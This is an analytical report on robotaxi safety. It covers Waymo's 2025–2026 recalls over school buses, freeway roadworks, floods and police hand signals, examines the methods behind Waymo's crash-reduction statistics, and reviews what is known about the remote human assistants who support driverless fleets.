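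Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to send out a special update, which reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. On 2 December it decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

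It also argued that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance had worked throughout. This is a fair point about the danger to a child in plain view, but it is less reassuring about a child who steps out from in front of the bus, where she may be hidden from every sensor on the car.

Waymo told Axios that it believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The Austin school district replied that five more incidents had occurred in November, after the company said it had updated the software, and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what evidence of lawbreaking should make a company take its cars off the road, and notes that Waymo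 could also have put safety drivers in them. In another attempt to solve the problem, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot to test them with seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

The best-documented incident happened after the recall. The NTSB reconstructed it from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

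Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A fifth human driver followed it, and no crash occurred.

The ADS had responded correctly until the agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The video feed may have been unclear, or the traffic passing the bus may have suggested that its signals were off, but both are guesses. It is also not known why the software needed the agent's input. If it had already detected the flashing lights, engineers could have required stronger evidence than a one-word reply from an agent in another state before the car moved.

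The five human drivers who passed school buses lend some support to Waymo's comparison with people. But each made a separate decision, while every Waymo car with the same software is liable to make the same mistake, and a school district can reasonably ask the company to correct it in all its cars at once.

The NTSB began looking into another Austin case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that every car had the update.

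This doesn't prove that the update had no effect. Only about eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. The update also addressed only some causes of the behaviour. It could not have prevented a remote agent's wrong answer, for example. In its query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

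### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars handled closures.

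On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up in a construction zone that month despite the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all four regions where they were available at the time, including Miami, according to SFist (2026).

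The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed the incursions to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an error of perception, whereas entering a recognised zone to avoid something else is a bad decision, perhaps based on a correct perception of the road. The report doesn't break down the 13 incidents by cause.

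Waymo's remedy included new software meant to help its cars recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards, and slow down if they might already be inside one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June.

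The incursions resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

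On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all the state's freeways, and it announced the order six days later. The order covered both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective measures. The DMV will consider lifting the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

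Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that its service continued to operate safely on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also halted commercial freeway rides in every other market but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to Potter, a company spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", a description that is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own count.

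Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, one recall followed eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes that Waymo recorded between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more cars entered roadworks on 9 November. It then added further restrictions, which reached every vehicle by 11 November.

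For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The Italian site TecnoAndroid, in *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, reports that Waymo is still working on a permanent solution. The June update evidently didn't fix the problem, but Waymo has not published enough to show whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in the spring.

### Floodwater, a hidden police officer and a running child

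On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads. The car sensed and interpreted the hazard well enough but still made the wrong decision.

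That same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy to 3,791 vehicles, keeping them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain without correcting the behaviour, and it relies on predicting where floods will occur. A month later, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further cases of cars driving into flooded areas, SFist reported.

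The second recall of 19 November concerned police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached a junction where police were directing traffic. It recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the traffic cleared, the car moved off without a signal to proceed and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight. The company has fixed the fault with a software update and knows of no other collision caused by it. A crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2026) describes a very similar collision, possibly the same one, in Austin in May, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

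The software needed to store the officer's last instruction. More cameras on the car might not have helped, since a lorry between the car and the officer would block most of them. A tracker similarly keeps a pedestrian's position for a few frames after she disappears, but an order to stop has to last until somebody cancels it.

The collision in Santa Monica is harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction to the queue braked but hit her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the Waymo car had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier.

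Waymo told Fox News that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with a human driver.

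The model assumes that the human driver was also doing 17 mph. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. On Waymo's figures, the square fell by:

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at just under 16 mph. If the Waymo car had kept to the 15 mph limit of the stretch of road it had just left, it would probably not have hit the girl. This rough calculation ignores where she would have been when a slower car arrived, but it suggests that the choice of speed mattered as much as the reaction, even though 17 mph was legal.

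NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around (*ODI Resume*, 2026). There is no official finding yet that the car did anything wrong.

### Where the failures occurred

The cases can be sorted by the step at which something went wrong, with human support as a separate category. Some cases involved failures at several steps.

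| Case | Failure | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Interpretation (changing label), decision (one-second delay), human support (distracted operator) | NTSB investigation |
| Cruise, 2023 | Sensing (woman's location), interpretation (type of impact), decision (pulling over) | Consultants hired by Cruise |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Decision, after a change to prediction | Waymo's recall report |
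| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human support (wrong answer) | NTSB preliminary report |
| Freeway closures, spring 2026 | Interpretation, decision or both | Waymo's recall report |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Decision | Waymo's recall report |
| Police hand signal, May 2026 | Interpretation (instruction not retained) | Waymo's recall report |
| Child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | None established | NTSB preliminary report |

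Of these incidents, only the Cruise crash involved a clear failure of sensing, which came after a person was already under the car. None involved a broken sensor, fog or deliberate interference. In the school bus and floodwater cases, the car had detected what it needed to, so a second independent perception channel or a better score on a detection benchmark would have helped little.

Sensor faults can be important even if they rarely appear in the public record. A car that loses its lidar and parks safely doesn't lead to a recall or a news story, so the record will contain few such faults if engineers handle them well. The cases are better evidence about which failures get past a mature company's existing safeguards. In Waymo's cases, these failures mostly occurred where the right behaviour depends on a rule or instruction, such as a stop arm, a line of cones or an officer's raised hand.

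Human support failed in very different ways in Tempe, where Uber's operator was expected to watch continuously but did not, and in Austin, where Waymo's agent only had to answer a question but answered it wrongly. The agent may have been paying full attention, so the usual remedies for a distracted driver would not necessarily help.

### Rates and unsettled causes

Case reports list incidents but seldom the miles driven, so they can't provide rates. Waymo recorded 13 incursions into freeway closures in April and May 2026 and 11 in October and November. These periods are hard to compare because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and added Austin to its freeway network in September. Without the number of freeway miles, or better still the number of closures its cars encountered, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update made incursions rarer. Rising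 counts can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

The incidents are also not independent of each other. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May, and five did so in Phoenix on one day in April. The cars ran the same software and, where they met the same closure, faced the same misleading scene. Seven incursions may therefore reveal only one fault, so a simple count is a poor measure of how many faults remain, although each car is a separate hazard to the road crew.

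The record also depends on how visible an incident is. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, so the school district could document violations without Waymo's help. Few construction sites have anything comparable, and most of what is known about vehicles entering them comes from Waymo.

Causes are often less certain than a recall notice suggests. Waymo's account of the priority-vehicle fault is specific and plausible, but NHTSA now wants to know what caused the incidents that followed the fix. The NTSB's reports on Austin and Santa Monica are preliminary, and Koopman expected the final ones to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, it is reasonable to say that a remote agent gave a wrong answer on 12 January, but not that poor training, a bad video feed or the wording of the question caused the error.

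Waymo usually responds to criticism of individual incidents by citing its overall record, which it says includes 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Even if that figure is right, a crash rate would not include the incidents behind the complaints about school buses and freeway closures, because Waymo reported no collisions in either recall.

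## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

When Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it is comparing its cars' rate of such crashes per million rider-only miles with an estimated rate for human drivers on similar streets. Rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle, whether or not it has a passenger. Most disputes concern the human rate, because nobody records human drivers' crashes and mileage in a form that matches the data from a taxi fleet.

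### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo's cars had 797 in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Many of these crashes are trivial. In 41% of the reported collisions that did not involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, according to Waymo's online Safety Impact hub. People seldom report such bumps, so the hub's main comparisons cover only crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag.

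For the human rate, Waymo divides the crashes in state police records by official estimates of miles driven. It makes three adjustments:

- It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, which leaves out freeways.
- It weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there, because people usually crash more often in dense districts.
- It raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that never reached the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo in effect divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which makes it 47% higher.

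Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbags.

The fleet and human crash rates also have to count the same thing. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's rate is measured per car, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make a fleet look almost twice as bad compared with human drivers.

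### Where the 95% and 82% come from

In November 2026, an article by Potter on California's freeway ban quoted Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes, and Scripps News quoted the 95% figure. Both figures come from the edition of the hub that covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives each reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, and the counts in the table are calculated from those two numbers. The intervals are calculated from the counts, on the assumption that the human crash rate is known exactly.

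| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes has risen with each recent edition. It was 92% for 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, and 94% for 220 million miles to the end of March (Waymo, 2026). The December edition also implies three serious crashes, so the percentage rose because the fleet added about 100 million miles without a fourth. That is a good result, but the count may be incomplete. Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. One late addition would lower the reduction to 93%.

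The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It is Waymo's research, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The hub applies the same methods to newer data, so reviewers have examined the methods but not the 95% figure.

Kusano and colleagues found that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and the hub shows the same pattern. It lists 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

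### What outside researchers found

The most useful independent check is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh and colleagues adjusted the driverless figures down instead of adjusting the human figures up. They read the account of every federally reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes.

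Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Some of the more specific results are based on very few crashes. The finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often is based on two collisions, and the apparently higher rate of crashes with cyclists is based on three.

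*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the mix of crash types without using mileage. It used a language model to sort the federal reports into standard categories. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half the share that they do among human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes made up roughly a fifth to a half of their share among human drivers. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. The method can't measure how often any fleet crashes, but its results match those of the mileage studies on which types of crash became rarer.

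Insurance claims offer a third kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo helped write the Swiss Re study and supplied the mileage data, so it is less independent than the IIHS work.

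### Other fleets

No other company has published enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes that a person might have reported to the police and found 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but they lacked the mileage data to calculate rates. Zoox began offering public rides only in 2025.

Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be expected to have 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, so a record of zero would be almost no evidence of safety. When Jang left out Waymo, the result for rear-end crashes was similar, but the uncertainty interval became very wide. The American reporting order doesn't apply to fleets in China, and independently checked crash rates do not seem to be available for them.

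### How much depends on the benchmark

The IIHS study also provides human injury rates, so readers can check Waymo's benchmark city by city. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles.

| City | IIHS human rate | Divided by 0.68 for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
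| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources give nearly the same benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times higher than the other source's. The city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 30% of the miles.

Waymo argues in its defence that its cars drive in the dense parts of the city, where people crash most. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate at the time, but they still consider it reasonable. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that uneven police reporting may distort the San Francisco result. The IIHS data support this, because 53% of recorded human crashes in the Bay Area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor Bay Area crashes were never recorded.

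So the higher benchmark is probably closer to the truth, but the result depends heavily on one adjustment. Using 1.87 instead would lower the overall injury reduction from 82% to 71%, and also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 57%. Waymo's cars still have the lower injury rate in each case, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than an interval of 79% to 85% implies.

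Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the human figures include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Critics cited by Infobae think the comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. That would cut the total by about an eighth. The insurance study also compared the driverless fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

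Nobody has a good comparison of robotaxi crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets can reasonably compare them with the average driver. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful professional driver would need a comparison that Waymo hasn't been able to make.

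### Empty cars

A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can get hurt, while a driverless car may be empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured somebody, against 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Excluding crashes of empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

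Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its better reply concerns airbags, which go off whether or not anybody is inside. Airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes, and this comparison doesn't rely on the correction for unreported crashes either. Empty cars therefore explain part of the difference in injuries but not most of it. (An empty car that cannot injure its driver is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.)

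### Roads and weather missing from the record

The hub's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and plans to publish one when it has enough. Leaving freeways out of both rates is fair, but it means the 95% and 82% figures are not evidence about freeway driving. Newspapers still quoted them in reports on a freeway ban.

Weather also limits the record. None of the five cities gets much snow, so neither the cars nor the human drivers had to deal with it. Waymo replies that local comparisons hold most conditions equal, which is true for those cities. It acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because official mileage is reported as an annual average. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since people crash more often late at night and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with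 27% of the human ones. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

### Mileage, redactions and software changes

Waymo supplies the mileage for its own studies and for the IIHS one, and no federal rule requires the company to report it. But at the benchmark rate, human drivers would have 183 injury crashes in about 49 million miles, so Waymo would have to have overstated its distance more than fivefold for the reduction in injury crashes to vanish. The reported mileage is also plausible. In the four cities that both editions of the hub cover, the fleet added 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. The December and June recalls suggest a fleet of about 3,500 cars, which works out to roughly 145 miles per car per day.

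The crash reports are weaker evidence. The companies write them, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives, some of which were entirely blank. They also judged 577 crashes too minor to report, but the federal data recorded some police involvement in 16% of those. Adding all 577 would raise the count by more than half. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its 68% reduction would shrink to about 50%. Jang had the same difficulty, as the narratives of many crashes that the police attended never mentioned the police.

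This problem affects Waymo's main measures less because they use coded entries for injuries and airbags, and police reports for serious crashes. Waymo argues that an unreported injury crash is highly unlikely, given the reporting rules and the sensors on its cars. However, companies don't always follow the rules. Cruise reached a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 after it failed to report its San Francisco pedestrian crash fully. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the property damage threshold for reporting, so counts of all reported crashes before and after that date are not comparable.

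The hub also pools data from every software version since the service began. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller samples give weaker statistics, that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. Subtracting one edition's totals from the next shows roughly how recent software has performed. Waymo had about 61 injury crashes in the 100 million miles added since December, or 0.6 per million, compared with 0.71 before. Some of the added miles are older ones from Atlanta, and the difference could be chance, but the figures show no sign that updates have made injuries more common. This comparison would miss a fault like the one that sent cars past school buses, which caused no reported collisions.

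### Whether the miles support a claim about deaths

Waymo doesn't claim a reduction in deaths, and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect one. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes.

The hub doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but counts any among the three serious crashes. If none was fatal, the 3/n bound gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 if one crash was fatal, 6.3 if two were and 7.8 if all three were.

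| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With no more than one fatal crash, the fleet would be below the human rate of 2.2. With two or three, it could still be as deadly as human drivers, or somewhat worse. Even the favourable cases depend on a benchmark that is probably too high, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and fewer people die on slower roads.

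The national figure is lower, at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), but it isn't a direct substitute. A national death rate counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, and one death may involve two vehicles.

Driverless fleets have not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they come from the company's own reconstructions.

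### Few injuries and an "imminent hazard"

The California DMV's order calling Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways does not contradict their low injury rate. The rate excludes freeways, and the order concerned incursions that had not yet injured anyone.

Crash rates omit much dangerous or disruptive behaviour. Scripps News reported that a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and coming within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. Waymo responded that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Both accounts can be true, since the fleet provides half a million trips a week.

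Crash statistics also don't count deaths that occur because a driverless car delayed an ambulance. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Waymo also leaves out collisions in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records treat human drivers the same way. This keeps the comparison with human drivers fair but omits the same kind of harm for both.

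An average can also hide a serious hazard. Waymo recorded 24 incursions into closed freeway lanes in the spring and autumn of 2026. If each had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring a road worker, a risk no road crew would accept, the expected number of serious injuries would be 2.4. Adding those to the three serious crashes on the hub, and ignoring the extra miles, would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%. The headline figure would hardly change because it averages the risk to a small group of workers over hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving.

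Shared software also makes the average a less reliable forecast. The hub's confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, but all the cars in a fleet can make the same mistake, and an update can give every car a new fault within days. A low injury rate up to June is good evidence about the software and roads of that period, but much weaker evidence about a fault introduced in July. The fault would show up in the rate only after it had hurt enough people to stand out from the total.

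## Evidence on remote human assistance

Rider-only miles count as driverless even if remote staff helped the car during the trip. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects the performance of its cars and its remote staff together, and nobody outside the company can separate the two. Most of what the public knows about these staff dates from early 2026, when the driverless truck developer Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In the same period, California's regulator asked Waymo about a power cut that had left its cars stopped in San Francisco's streets.

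### One request, step by step

When a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are dark, its software treats the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first sends a request for confirmation. A dispatch system passes the request to an available human agent certified for that type of question. According to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, the agent looks at the car's camera feeds and sensor data and sends back an answer or a suggested path.

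According to Waymo's letter to Markey, remote agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the automated driving system (ADS) keeps controlling the car's motion and analyzing the scene. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases, the ADS resolves the question before the agent replies. If an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against current sensor data, then uses, delays or rejects it. In Waymo's example, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. After answering, the agent returns to a shared pool and may next get a question from a different city.

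Other companies divide the work between vehicle and remote agent differently. Motional's car sends the agent a plan to approve or change. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so a mistaken approval could remove a restriction on the vehicle as well as wrongly resolve its uncertainty. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

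### Why delay matters more in remote driving

A remote driver sees video of the road after a delay. If the delay is 300 milliseconds, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has travelled 4.5 m since the camera recorded the scene. It travels farther while the driver reacts, and another 4.5 m if the driver's command takes as long to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on his inquiry, cites a 2019 study as suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous.

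Speed limits reduce how far a car travels during a delay. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. According to Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote driving.

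The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers to Markey's staff. The delays are for one direction.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | Delay (milliseconds) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 (worst case 500) | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not given |
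| Nuro | United States | No | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 | Not given |

Markey's report seems to overstate the risk that Waymo's longer network delay to the Philippines poses for remote assistance. The extra distance adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, while the agent needs several seconds to look and answer. An outdated answer is a real hazard, since a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 7 m during a five-second exchange, but most of that delay comes from the agent, not the network. The report also says that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

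### Staffing, and the missing request rate

Waymo told Markey in a letter that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. In the same letter, Waymo classed the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gave both numbers. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

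All seven companies withheld how often their vehicles request help, and the published staffing figures are consistent with very different levels of vehicle independence. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week at the time, and 70 agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour covered about 340 miles. The cars would be getting an answer every 2.8 miles if each agent handled a request every 30 seconds without a pause, or every 340 miles if each agent handled one an hour.

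Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially. Motional says unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Because this is a share of interactions, an increase in other kinds of request could produce the same drop.

### Attention, awareness and the wording of a question

People watching for rare events get worse at spotting them over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which target detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists long stretches on one task, dull work, infrequent critical events and poor displays among the causes. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on drivers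 who supervise partly automated cars on highways. These drivers have very little to do and can lose the readiness they need when the automation fails to respond to a threat.

Watching for hours while little happens describes the job of Uber's operator in Tempe better than that of a remote assistant. Waymo's agents don't watch cars drive, and Tesla's monitor a queue of requests. Answering requests spares them this, but they enter each scene without having seen what led up to it. An agent who connects to a car waiting behind a bus, for example, hasn't seen the bus stop or the children walk towards it, as a driver would have.

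*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested how well people can assist driverless vehicles remotely. Its 34 participants had the professional background that German law requires of a "technical supervisor" for such vehicles. They handled typical requests in a simulator while doing a second task, and still understood each scene well enough to resolve it quickly. This is encouraging evidence that the job is feasible, but the study evaluated its own prototype workplace. Typical scenarios are also a mild test, because serious mistakes are likely to come from scenes that only look typical.

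Shift length may matter too. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks of unspecified length. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when requests pile up. An agent who handles one request at a time doesn't divide attention between vehicles, but one who switches streets every few seconds may wrongly apply an assumption about one street to the next.

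The wording of a request could also influence the answer. In Austin, an agent wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a school bus with active signals was in the car's view. An agent would have to find the lights to answer a question such as "what are the lights on this bus doing?" Whether the wording contributed to the error in Austin is unknown.

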